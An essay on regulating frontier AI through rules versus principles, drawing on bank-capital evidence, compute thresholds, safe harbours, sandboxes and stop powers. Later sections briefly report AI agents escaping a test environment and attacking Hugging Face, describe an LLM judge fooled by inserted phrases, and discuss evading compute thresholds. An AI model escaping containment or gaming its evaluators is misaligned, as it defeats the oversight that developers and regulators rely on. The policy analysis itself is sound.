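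In Basel II, agreed in 2004, regulators let banks use their own models instead. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank needed to have used it internally for at least three years. The formula and the 8% minimum were fixed rules, but the bank supplied the most important input, the probability of default.

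*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared German banks' estimates of default probability with what happened to the loans, using the central bank's records of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, only 45 of the largest had adopted models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under its models and others still under the fixed weights. The bank estimated default probabilities for both, but a low estimate reduced the required capital only for the loans under the models.

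Behn and colleagues compared different banks' estimates of the same company's default risk in the same year, which should have been similar. Where the estimate affected the bank's capital requirement, it was 22 to 29% lower. Yet those loans defaulted more often than the others. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

Banks underreported default risk most for the loans where doing so most reduced their capital requirements. Under the Basel formula, a small reduction in a very low default estimate greatly reduces the capital requirement. For the quarter of loans they rated safest, banks predicted that 0.06% would default within a year, but 0.53% did. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another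 €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans.

None of this proves that anyone falsified a number. Risk estimates for existing loans did not suddenly drop when a portfolio moved to the models, and the bias was worse in loans that banks made after the reform. The same pattern could arise innocently, because a bank whose model underestimates a company's risk will offer it the cheapest loan, win the business, and end up with many borrowers it has misjudged. The higher interest rates suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, although Behn and colleagues could work out the rates for only a small share of the loans. The approved models were also slightly better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the risk overall.

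Risk weights matched losses less well in the version of Basel II that let banks estimate more of the inputs, though Behn and colleagues had too little data to be sure of this. The result is weak evidence against the idea that supervisors had made the models too rigid by requiring permission to change an approved model, since more freedom should then have helped.

Supervisors had approved all these models. They had hundreds to examine, reviewed each one separately and did not see the interest rates on the loans. An AI regulator would have a similar problem with safety frameworks, because the developer runs the tests that determine which safeguards its model needs. The German study suggests comparing the test results with something the developer produces for another purpose, such as what it tells customers about the model's ability to find software flaws.

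### A cruder measure that did better

The leverage ratio is a simpler measure that ignores risk. It divides a bank's capital by its total assets, counting every asset equally. Suppose two banks each have €6 billion of capital and €100 billion of identical unsecured loans, and the borrowers' true chance of default is 0.54% a year. Bank B reports this accurately, while Bank A reports 0.38%, an understatement at the upper end of what Behn and colleagues found. The risk weights below come from their calculations with the Basel formula.

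| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of default | 0.38% | 0.54% |
| Risk weight | 65% | 76% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €65bn | €76bn |
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Leverage ratio | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Bank A passes the 8% test, while Bank B, which reported honestly, narrowly fails it. If Bank A corrected its model, its risk-weighted ratio would fall from 9.2% to 7.9%, even though it had lost no money. Its leverage ratio would stay at 6%, because that ratio doesn't depend on how risky the bank thinks its borrowers are.

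*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) tested whether risk-weighted capital ratios or simpler leverage ratios had given better warning of the 2008 crisis. In a sample of about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, those 37 had much the same risk-weighted ratios as the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

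Haldane and Madouros explain this by how much a complex measure requires someone to estimate. A large bank's models might contain thousands or even millions of parameters, based on 20 or 30 years of data that barely cover one financial crisis. A model that fits such a short history closely will fit coincidences as well as lasting patterns. In another test, they tried to predict American bank failures from five indicators that resemble the components of the examiners' CAMELS ratings. With data on only 100 banks, the five indicators together did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With data on 1,000 banks, the five indicators still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. An elaborate formula for an AI model's risk would have even less history behind it, because regulators have seen very few serious AI accidents and no catastrophes.

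The main result reversed when Haldane and Madouros looked at 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not. Small banks' risks may be easier to measure. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reveal.

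If the second explanation is right, it undermines the case for relying on the leverage ratio. The ratio may have predicted failure well among the largest banks partly because many of them did not yet have to meet one. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to manage it. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge this problem. Their large-bank sample also covers only one crisis. Arturo Estrella and colleagues had earlier studied American bank failures between 1989 and 1993. They found that the two ratios did about equally well over periods of less than two years, but that the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer ones. De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, was persuaded that simple rules predict crises better in most environments, but the small American banks seem to be an exception.

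A leverage ratio used alone rewards banks for holding risky assets. Bank B could replace its loans with much riskier ones at twice the interest rate and still report 6%. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2020) found that the large American banks covered by a new leverage rule moved into riskier, higher-yielding securities. They began almost as soon as regulators finalised the rule in 2014, four years before it took effect. However, another version of the study (Morgan, Choi and Holcomb) found that the banks' overall risk did not rise, apparently because those most constrained by the rule also raised a lot of capital.

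European evidence is similarly reassuring. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *Basel III Leverage Ratio*, estimate that banks bound by a leverage ratio increased their risk-weighted assets by 1.5 to 2.5% of total assets, and conclude that the extra capital more than offset this. Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena, in *Leverage ratio and risk-taking*, found that British banks subject to the ratio did not take on riskier assets.

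Regulators now use both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio. Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, and a 2017 revision barred banks from using their own models to reduce risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The leverage ratio may constrain a bank that understates its risks, while the risk-weighted ratio should constrain one that holds many risky assets. But a good measure can still have its minimum set too low, as the 3% figure shows. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio of more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

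"The Dog and the Frisbee", a 2012 paper on bank regulation, recommends a shorter rulebook and fewer, much more experienced supervisors, because officials who have to check thousands of details may overlook the danger that matters. It does not propose replacing supervisors' judgement with rules, so its evidence is stronger against complicated rules than against discretion.

### Counting computation

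The best-known fixed numbers in AI law are compute thresholds, which determine whether a developer has extra duties based on how much computation was used to train its model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's is ten times that.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's. Nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous, and two developers with the same figure get the same result.

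A breach of a numerical limit is easy to prove only if officials can see the figure. Police can measure a driver's speed from the roadside, but a training run takes place inside data centres that the developer owns or rents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several campaign groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about computation.

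The thresholds are also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months since 2012. At that pace, matching a model trained with 10^25 operations in mid-2023 would have taken about an eighth as many two years later, well below the EU's threshold.

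Developers can also use computation after training. A model that writes out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt, can beat a larger model that answers at once. This extra computation doesn't count toward the training total. Someone with a large computing budget can therefore make the same model more capable than it was when the developer compared it with the threshold.

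Distillation weakens the thresholds further. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate such training data, but the amounts are small. If the 200-billion-parameter model above wrote 100 billion tokens of examples, it would use about 4 × 10^22 operations, less than half a percent of the EU's threshold. The small model would stay far below the threshold unless the law also counted the computation used to train the large one.

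The EU's threshold can also cover models that are nowhere near the frontier, because cheaper computing power lets more companies afford 10^25 operations. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising it would spare those companies but miss more small models with dangerous abilities. No single threshold can fix both errors, because computation is becoming a less reliable measure of capability.

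The two laws differ considerably in how easily officials can correct the number.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Effect of crossing it | The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk | The model counts as a frontier model, but the heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
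| Who can change it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The legislature |

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model to be as capable as those above, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. This discretion is a sensible way to limit the damage from a badly set threshold, but it leaves a developer just below the threshold unsure whether it has extra duties.

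Officials who have the power to revise a threshold may not use it. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations.

Some critics would rather replace the thresholds than update them. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models, with a trigger such as how much a company spends on AI research and development. California's revenue test is a partial step in this direction. Spending is still a number officials can check, and a large developer could not escape the trigger by distilling a model. But the trigger would miss a small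 company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Another option is to test what each model can do, but that brings back the problem of deciding which tests to use and what result is too dangerous.

The thresholds are easier to defend as a way to choose which models deserve attention than as a measure of danger. Crossing one is legal and only brings duties that a developer may find easy to meet, so an error does less harm than it would if the law banned every model above the threshold.

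### Obeying a rule and defeating it

Efficiency gains and cheaper hardware make a threshold less effective even when no one is trying to evade it. Firms can also undermine fixed rules deliberately through creative compliance, and one of the best-documented cases is the investment bank Lehman Brothers before it failed in September 2008.

Lehman often raised cash through repurchase agreements, or "repos", in which a bank hands over bonds for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the bonds and the debt both stay on the bank's balance sheet. But under the American accounting standard of the time, a repo counted as a sale if the bank gave up effective control of the bonds. Control depended partly on whether the bank had received enough cash to replace the bonds if the other side failed to return them. The standard's guidance gave bonds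 worth about 102% of the cash as an example of keeping control. Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105% of the cash and recorded a sale, a transaction that became known as Repo 105.

Just before the end of a quarter, when it had to publish its accounts, Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts. A few days later it borrowed again and bought the bonds back. In the second quarter of 2008, this took about $50 billion off the balance sheet and let Lehman report net leverage (a measure of assets relative to capital, where lower looks safer) of 12.1 instead of 13.9. These figures come from Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the collapse. Lehman could not find an American law firm to confirm that the deals were true sales, so it relied on an opinion under English law and did them through its London subsidiary.

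Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, defended the accounting. Valukas thought that Lehman's executives might still be liable for misleading investors, even if the bank had followed the accounting standard exactly. But the general duty not to mislead investors had not deterred Lehman, and American authorities never charged any of its executives over Repo 105. In 2011, about a decade after Lehman began using Repo 105, the standard-setters removed the test it had exploited. In 2015, Ernst & Young paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York State.

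The Lehman case is a problem for supporters of the leverage ratio, because Lehman was making its leverage look lower than it was. A rule based on average leverage over the quarter would have been much harder to evade. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, since a developer could legally end a training run just under 10^26 operations and let the model reason for longer to make up the difference.

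### When principles are more certain than rules

Lawyers usually respond to creative compliance by adding another rule. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that adding more and more detail can make the law less certain, and Black later argued the same. The Basel agreements grew from 30 pages to 347 and then 616, by Haldane and Madouros's count.

In Braithwaite's theory, rules provide more certainty than principles when the regulated conduct is simple, stable and of no great economic importance, and the reverse is true when it is complex, changes often and involves a lot of money. He thought combining a binding principle with detailed rules that only illustrate it could provide more certainty than either alone. A company could follow the illustrations with some confidence but could not use their wording to get around the principle. Certainty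 would be greatest if inspectors and companies also met regularly to work out a shared understanding of what the principle requires.

The theory draws partly on Braithwaite's research with Valerie Braithwaite on nursing homes. American inspectors worked with more than 500 federal requirements, many of them precise, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad ones, such as whether a home felt "homelike". Despite these broader standards, the Australians' ratings were much more consistent. No inspector can check 500 things in one visit, so each American inspector concentrated on some requirements and neglected others. The Australians could cover all 31, and discussed them with colleagues, staff and residents before deciding.

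This is good evidence that precise wording doesn't guarantee consistent results, but weaker evidence that broad wording produces them. American bank examiners also applied a broad test and still disagreed, in a field that fits Braithwaite's description of complex and lucrative conduct. State and federal teams took turns examining banks, so they had fewer chances than the Australian inspectors to settle their differences. Inspectors can also see whether residents are clean and ask them whether they are happy, while a bank's weakness may stay hidden for years.

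Braithwaite's theory applies to kinds of conduct, so it doesn't imply that every duty in a complicated industry should be written as a principle. Reporting an incident within five days is a simple duty, even if the model involved is complicated. The theory more strongly supports using principles for duties such as keeping risk acceptable, where any list of tests would soon be out of date and developers have billions of dollars at stake.

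Even there, it holds only if the people who apply the principle develop a shared understanding of it. Regular discussion is easy to arrange because there are so few frontier developers. But if the discussions are private, like those of the Code's taskforce, companies that don't take part gain no certainty. Officials also have much less experience to build on than nursing inspectors did, because nobody has seen enough dangerous models to know what adequate safeguards look like. The AI Office could test how far its officials share an understanding by having two teams assess the same safety framework independently and comparing their verdicts.

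## Ways to limit discretion while keeping requirements adaptable

Braithwaite's combination of a binding principle and illustrative rules leaves open what happens when a company follows an illustration exactly and its model still causes harm. Britain's banks learned that following the detailed rules might not protect them. A legislature that wants to guarantee protection for companies that follow the rules can create a safe harbour.

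### Safe harbours

Calfee and Craswell's model gives a rough idea of how a safe harbour would change spending. The firm in the earlier example faced a $40 million penalty and thought the authorities would require $10 million of spending on average. Suppose the regulator publishes a list of measures that cost $15 million and promises not to fine anyone who takes them. If the firm's uncertainty had a standard deviation of $10 million, it was spending $19.7 million and can now cut that to $15 million. If the standard deviation was $20 million, the firm was spending nothing and faced an expected penalty of nearly $28 million, so it will now spend $15 million too. In both cases, the firm has no reason to spend more, even if its own engineers find a danger that the listed measures don't address.

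California considered a generous safe harbour in the 2025 draft of Senate Bill 813, under which private organisations would have certified AI developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The policy group Fathom, which backed the bill, wanted companies to volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care in exchange for some protection from liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

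That version stalled, and the one Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such defence. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the court its audit but can't know in advance how much it will count. This leaves some legal uncertainty so that a careless audit cannot defeat a victim's claim.

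A safe harbour can also protect a company from fines without limiting its liability to victims. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities will not fine a company for breaches while it tests a system in an official sandbox, provided it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

Some evidence suggests that safe harbours encourage disclosure. In 1995 Congress protected American companies from many shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology companies published more forecasts afterwards. A similar protection might encourage AI developers to report near misses. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would not give developers a safe harbour for passing an examination, but would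 never penalise them for a truthful disclosure alone.

### Advance rulings

Unlike a safe harbour, which is open to every company, an advance ruling answers one company's question about its own plans. The American tax authority has issued such rulings for decades. A taxpayer describes a planned transaction, and the ruling binds the authority if the description was accurate. The authority publishes the ruling without the taxpayer's name, but other taxpayers can't rely on it.

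An AI developer could ask in the same way whether its planned tests were adequate for a particular model. Officials might find that question easier to answer than defining "adequate" for everyone, and the developer would get its answer before release. As with the FSA's confirmed guidance, though, a ruling is of little use unless it binds the regulator.

Rulings also take a lot of staff time. From 1962 the European Commission let companies notify it of agreements that might break competition law and ask for an exemption. It received tens of thousands of notifications within a few years. The Commission formally decided very few of them and sent many companies informal letters that did not bind the courts. In 2004 it ended the system and left companies to assess their own agreements.

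Five AI developers would not overwhelm a regulator with requests in this way, but each request could take months of technical work. A deadline would help the developer, but if silence counted as approval, an overworked regulator would end up approving plans it had not read. Rulings would also be hard to publish. With only five companies, removing the developer's name would do little to hide its identity, and removing the facts of the case would make the ruling much less useful to the other four.

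### Turning practice into rules, and letting rules expire

Schuett and colleagues want the law to move from principles to rules as good practice emerges. But someone has to decide when a practice is settled, and a regulator that likes its discretion may keep putting off that decision. ARI would therefore make the regulator review its minimum standards for safety frameworks on a fixed cycle, whereas California's SB 813 only requires officials to review their criteria for auditors "regularly". Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would draw on developers' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and the results of examinations. It could relax technical requirements as methods improved, but no review could reduce the public's safety margin.

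A fixed review cycle limits officials' discretion over timing, but a standard that can only rise may discourage developers from revealing better methods. ARI expects that when one developer demonstrates a stronger measure, the regulator may require more of everyone at the next review. Soviet factory managers held back output because planners raised the targets of factories that exceeded them. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A developer might hide a promising safety method for the same reason, unless the method would cost its rivals more than it costs the developer.

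ARI would also end the whole regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law that has aged badly, but it can also end a law that most of them support. America's security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate did not act, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Putting the expiry date on a safe harbour is less risky, because the broad duty continues after the safe harbour ends.

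### What regulatory sandboxes have achieved

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues hope that companies and officials will use regulatory sandboxes to work out what vague duties mean. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs the oldest one, in which financial firms test new products on real customers under its supervision and without some of the usual rules. It opened for applications in 2016, and by 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries.

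In the first year of testing, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, according to CMS Law-Now. Forty per cent of participants had raised money during or after their tests. But the FCA had selected these firms, and many might have succeeded without its help.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) compared sandbox participants with other start-ups founded in the same industry and year, using 46 matched pairs for the firms' accounts and 38 for fundraising. Participants did better than the matched firms, but no better after entering the sandbox than before, which suggests that the sandbox attracted or selected good firms more than it improved them. The evidence is mixed, since the paper also cites a study by Cornelli and others that found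 participants raised about 15% more money after entry.

The benefits to other firms were clearer. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry, and other start-ups there raised more money. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that later firms can copy what the regulator has accepted. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms could expect approval for the same method. Published interpretations are supposed to bring much the same benefit.

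These studies measured the size of firms, the number of new firms and the money they raised. They did not count customers who lost savings or bought something unsuitable, so they do not show that sandboxes make products safer. Sandboxes limit harm by keeping trials small, which works for a payment app with a few hundred users. But a limit on users would not have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had none.

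### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose putting private regulators between the government and AI companies. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic.) The government would set the outcomes and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one but could switch to another. The private regulators would write detailed requirements, build tools to check compliance and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. They would compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency.

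Hadfield and Clark apply this approach to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. A group of government experts would license private regulators, which would test models by attacking their safeguards. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its methods gave "high confidence" that a model could withstand the best attacks known. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant and refine the definition as they saw more applicants. The private regulators would give developers more specific requirements, and might have better engineers than the government could hire. The experts would still interpret a broad principle, but they would apply it to the private regulators rather than to developers.

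Developers could hire whichever private regulator was most lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite two past failures of oversight. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 crisis, and the law shielded them from liability for their mistakes. American aviation officials had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes. Hadfield and Clark want the government to check private regulators' results and revoke their licences if necessary, and they think overseeing five or ten regulators would be easier than overseeing a thousand AI companies.

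There are few frontier developers, however. If five developers divided their business among three regulators, each regulator would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost it half or all of its income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition would be difficult to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate. Their proposal therefore seems better suited to businesses that use AI, such as banks and employers, than to frontier developers.

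The government could also change how private regulators earn money. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such a market, warns against paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Companies would adjust their behaviour to how closely they were watched, which would discourage regulators from investing in better methods. In the model, it works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the money when they miss something they should have caught. But this requires the government to be able to find what they missed.

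Insurers might also act as private regulators. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win market share, which is another form of leniency. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, prefers a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Developers could not shop around for a lenient insurer, and each would want the others to be careful because they would share the losses.

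ARI would let developers choose only some of their examiners. At first, the government would do all the examinations. Once enough qualified private verifiers existed, each developer would also hire one for each area of risk. Later, the government would assign a second verifier in place of its own main examination. A marked difference between two assessments would trigger a review. Fees would pass through a fund controlled by the regulator, much as in the Gujarat audit experiment.

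California's new law is weaker on this point. SB 813 lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result, and it does not require any company to hire a verifier. From 2029, a companion law bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, but OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

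### Two proposals for stopping a developer

The American government has held back frontier models without clear rules. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Its own blueprint would also let officials stop a developer, but they would have to follow written criteria and face court review.

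*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes putting an independent supervisor inside each frontier laboratory. The supervisor would have the same access as an employee but would be funded through a pool to which every laboratory contributed. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set amount of computation, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox.

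| | Rosenbacke and colleagues | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A contract at first, then legislation | A federal statute |
| Who is covered | Laboratories that sign | Developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend $100 million a year on training |
| Emergency stop | Short, and only the outside body can extend it | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for longer |
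| Appeal | A "fast right of appeal" | Expedited court ruling, then ordinary appeals |
| Staff moves | A cooling-off period before joining the laboratory | Limits on moves between examiners and developers |

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require the supervisor to record its decisions not to act and have someone review them. They cite Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Published reasons for inaction would be especially useful in the United States, where courts rarely review a decision not to enforce the law. But writing reasons takes time, and officials who expect criticism may choose whatever is easiest to defend, or keep gathering evidence as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

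ARI's 72-hour limit would greatly improve on the nine years that the broadcasters in *Fox* waited. If the government asked for an extension, the order would stay in force until the court ruled, but would lapse if the court took too long. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. But judges would have to understand difficult technical evidence very quickly, and a wrongful order could still spoil a product launch.

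Another part of ARI's blueprint gives officials much more power. It would halt further development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The blueprint sets no 72-hour limit on this halt. An official could therefore put heavy pressure on a developer just by continuing to disagree, so this halt needs a deadline and an appeal at least as much as an emergency order does.

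American law already imposes a cooling-off period on senior bank examiners, who must wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. Neither proposal specifies how long the period should be for AI regulators, and a long one could deter engineers who want to return to industry later from joining a regulator.

Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal could start sooner than ARI's because it doesn't need Congress, but a laboratory could withdraw from the contract when a stop became expensive. They also leave important details for later, such as how much evidence a stop requires. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, as they disclose.)

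### A formal role for public-interest groups

A developer's right of appeal does not correct decisions that are too lenient. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, in which a public-interest group would see all the information the regulator had, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to bring a case.

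In Laffont and Tirole's model, tripartism makes it more expensive for a firm to buy silence. The firm in the earlier example could offer at most 20, and the official wanted at least 15. If the firm also had to pay a group that wanted at least 10, it could not afford both. Companies might capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

Since 1972 the US Clean Water Act has let citizens sue polluters, unless the government is already pursuing a case diligently. Factories have to report what they discharge, so an outside group can compare those figures with the limits in the permit. Enforcing "reasonable" AI safeguards would be much harder for such a group, because it would have no fixed limit to point to and might need to see dangerous information about biological weapons.

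SB 813 gives public-interest groups a much smaller role. California officials need to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate". The working groups on standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law doesn't reserve a place for consumer or worker representatives.

### Could a language model predict the regulator's answer?

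A company would not need to wait for an advance ruling if software could reliably predict the regulator's decision. Sarkar (2026) tested this in August in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, using the British requirement that financial promotions be "fair, clear and not misleading" and the Consumer Duty to deliver good outcomes. The benchmark has 168 imaginary promotions for cryptoassets, including some that Sarkar reworded or doctored to confuse the LLM judges.

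The best judge on ordinary promotions, a language model with 120 billion parameters, was right 96% of the time on the first requirement and 74% of the time on the Consumer Duty. Its confidence initially differed from its accuracy by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. A statistical correction based on 20 examples reduced the gap to between 4 and 10 points.

The judge was also easy to game. Sarkar added phrases such as "Client can absorb a total loss" to promotions that broke the Consumer Duty, without changing what the promotions were selling. The judge's accuracy fell from 74% to 27%, which is much worse than guessing. On the other requirement, it still got 92% of the doctored promotions right. A second language model from a different family agreed with the judge on the doctored Consumer Duty cases only slightly more often than chance.

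The benchmark is small, with only 28 doctored promotions, and Sarkar alone decided the correct answers. The same language model wrote and judged the promotions. Stronger models might do better, but they would not remove the conflict between making decisions predictable and preventing gaming. If developers could run their safety frameworks through the regulator's judge in advance, they would know whether they would pass, but they could also keep rewording the frameworks until they did. A secret judge would be harder to game but would give developers no warning. A language model might be more useful for checking officials, by flagging past decisions that seem inconsistent so that the officials can be asked to explain them.

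### One duty in a combined design

A legislature that wanted to stop AI agents from escaping during tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could combine a broad duty with several of these designs. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Part of the law | What it says |
|---|---|
| Broad duty | Developers must take reasonable care to keep models under test out of other people's systems |
| Fixed minimum | Before testing a frontier model's hacking ability, a separate team must spend five days trying to break out of the test environment. The developer must report any escape within five days |
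| Safe harbour, for 12 months | The regulator will not fine a developer that also removes every connection to the internet, direct or indirect, and can shut the test down within an hour. This does not cover dangers the developer already knew about |
| Appeal | A judge and two engineers decide within ten days. A developer can challenge an order, and a recognised public-interest group can challenge a refusal to act |

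A developer that skips the five-day exercise has broken the law even if nothing escapes, and the regulator can prove it from the test records. The developer can't avoid the exercise by giving its model a lower risk rating, because the requirement applies to every frontier model whose hacking ability the developer tests.

Suppose a developer meets the minimum but keeps an internal service that fetches software from the internet, because its engineers think close monitoring is safer than isolation. The developer is outside the safe harbour but has not necessarily broken the law. It can ask for an advance ruling or defend its method later as reasonable care. If the regulator orders it to stop, the panel has ten days to decide whether the monitoring is good enough. A broad duty allows such experiments, but the developer bears the legal risk.

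A third developer follows every step in the safe harbour, but its agents escape through a hardware flaw that nobody knew about, and it reports the escape on time. The regulator can order repairs and tighten the safe harbour for later tests, but it can't fine the developer for this escape. Anyone whose systems the agents damaged can still sue. If the regulator decides no change is needed, it has to publish its reasons, and a public-interest group can ask the panel to review them.

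The expiry date makes the regulator reconsider its list every year, but a developer planning a test for the thirteenth month doesn't know what the next list will require. Publishing the new list three months early would help, though officials would have to decide with three months less evidence. Nobody has tried this combination on frontier developers, so there is no good evidence on whether 12 months is too long or too short.

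The exception for known dangers could cause the most trouble. According to a United Nations scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The appeal panel would have to decide whether seeing the traffic counted as knowing about the danger. If it did, a developer could lose its protection over almost any odd log entry, but if it did not, developers would have a reason not to investigate.
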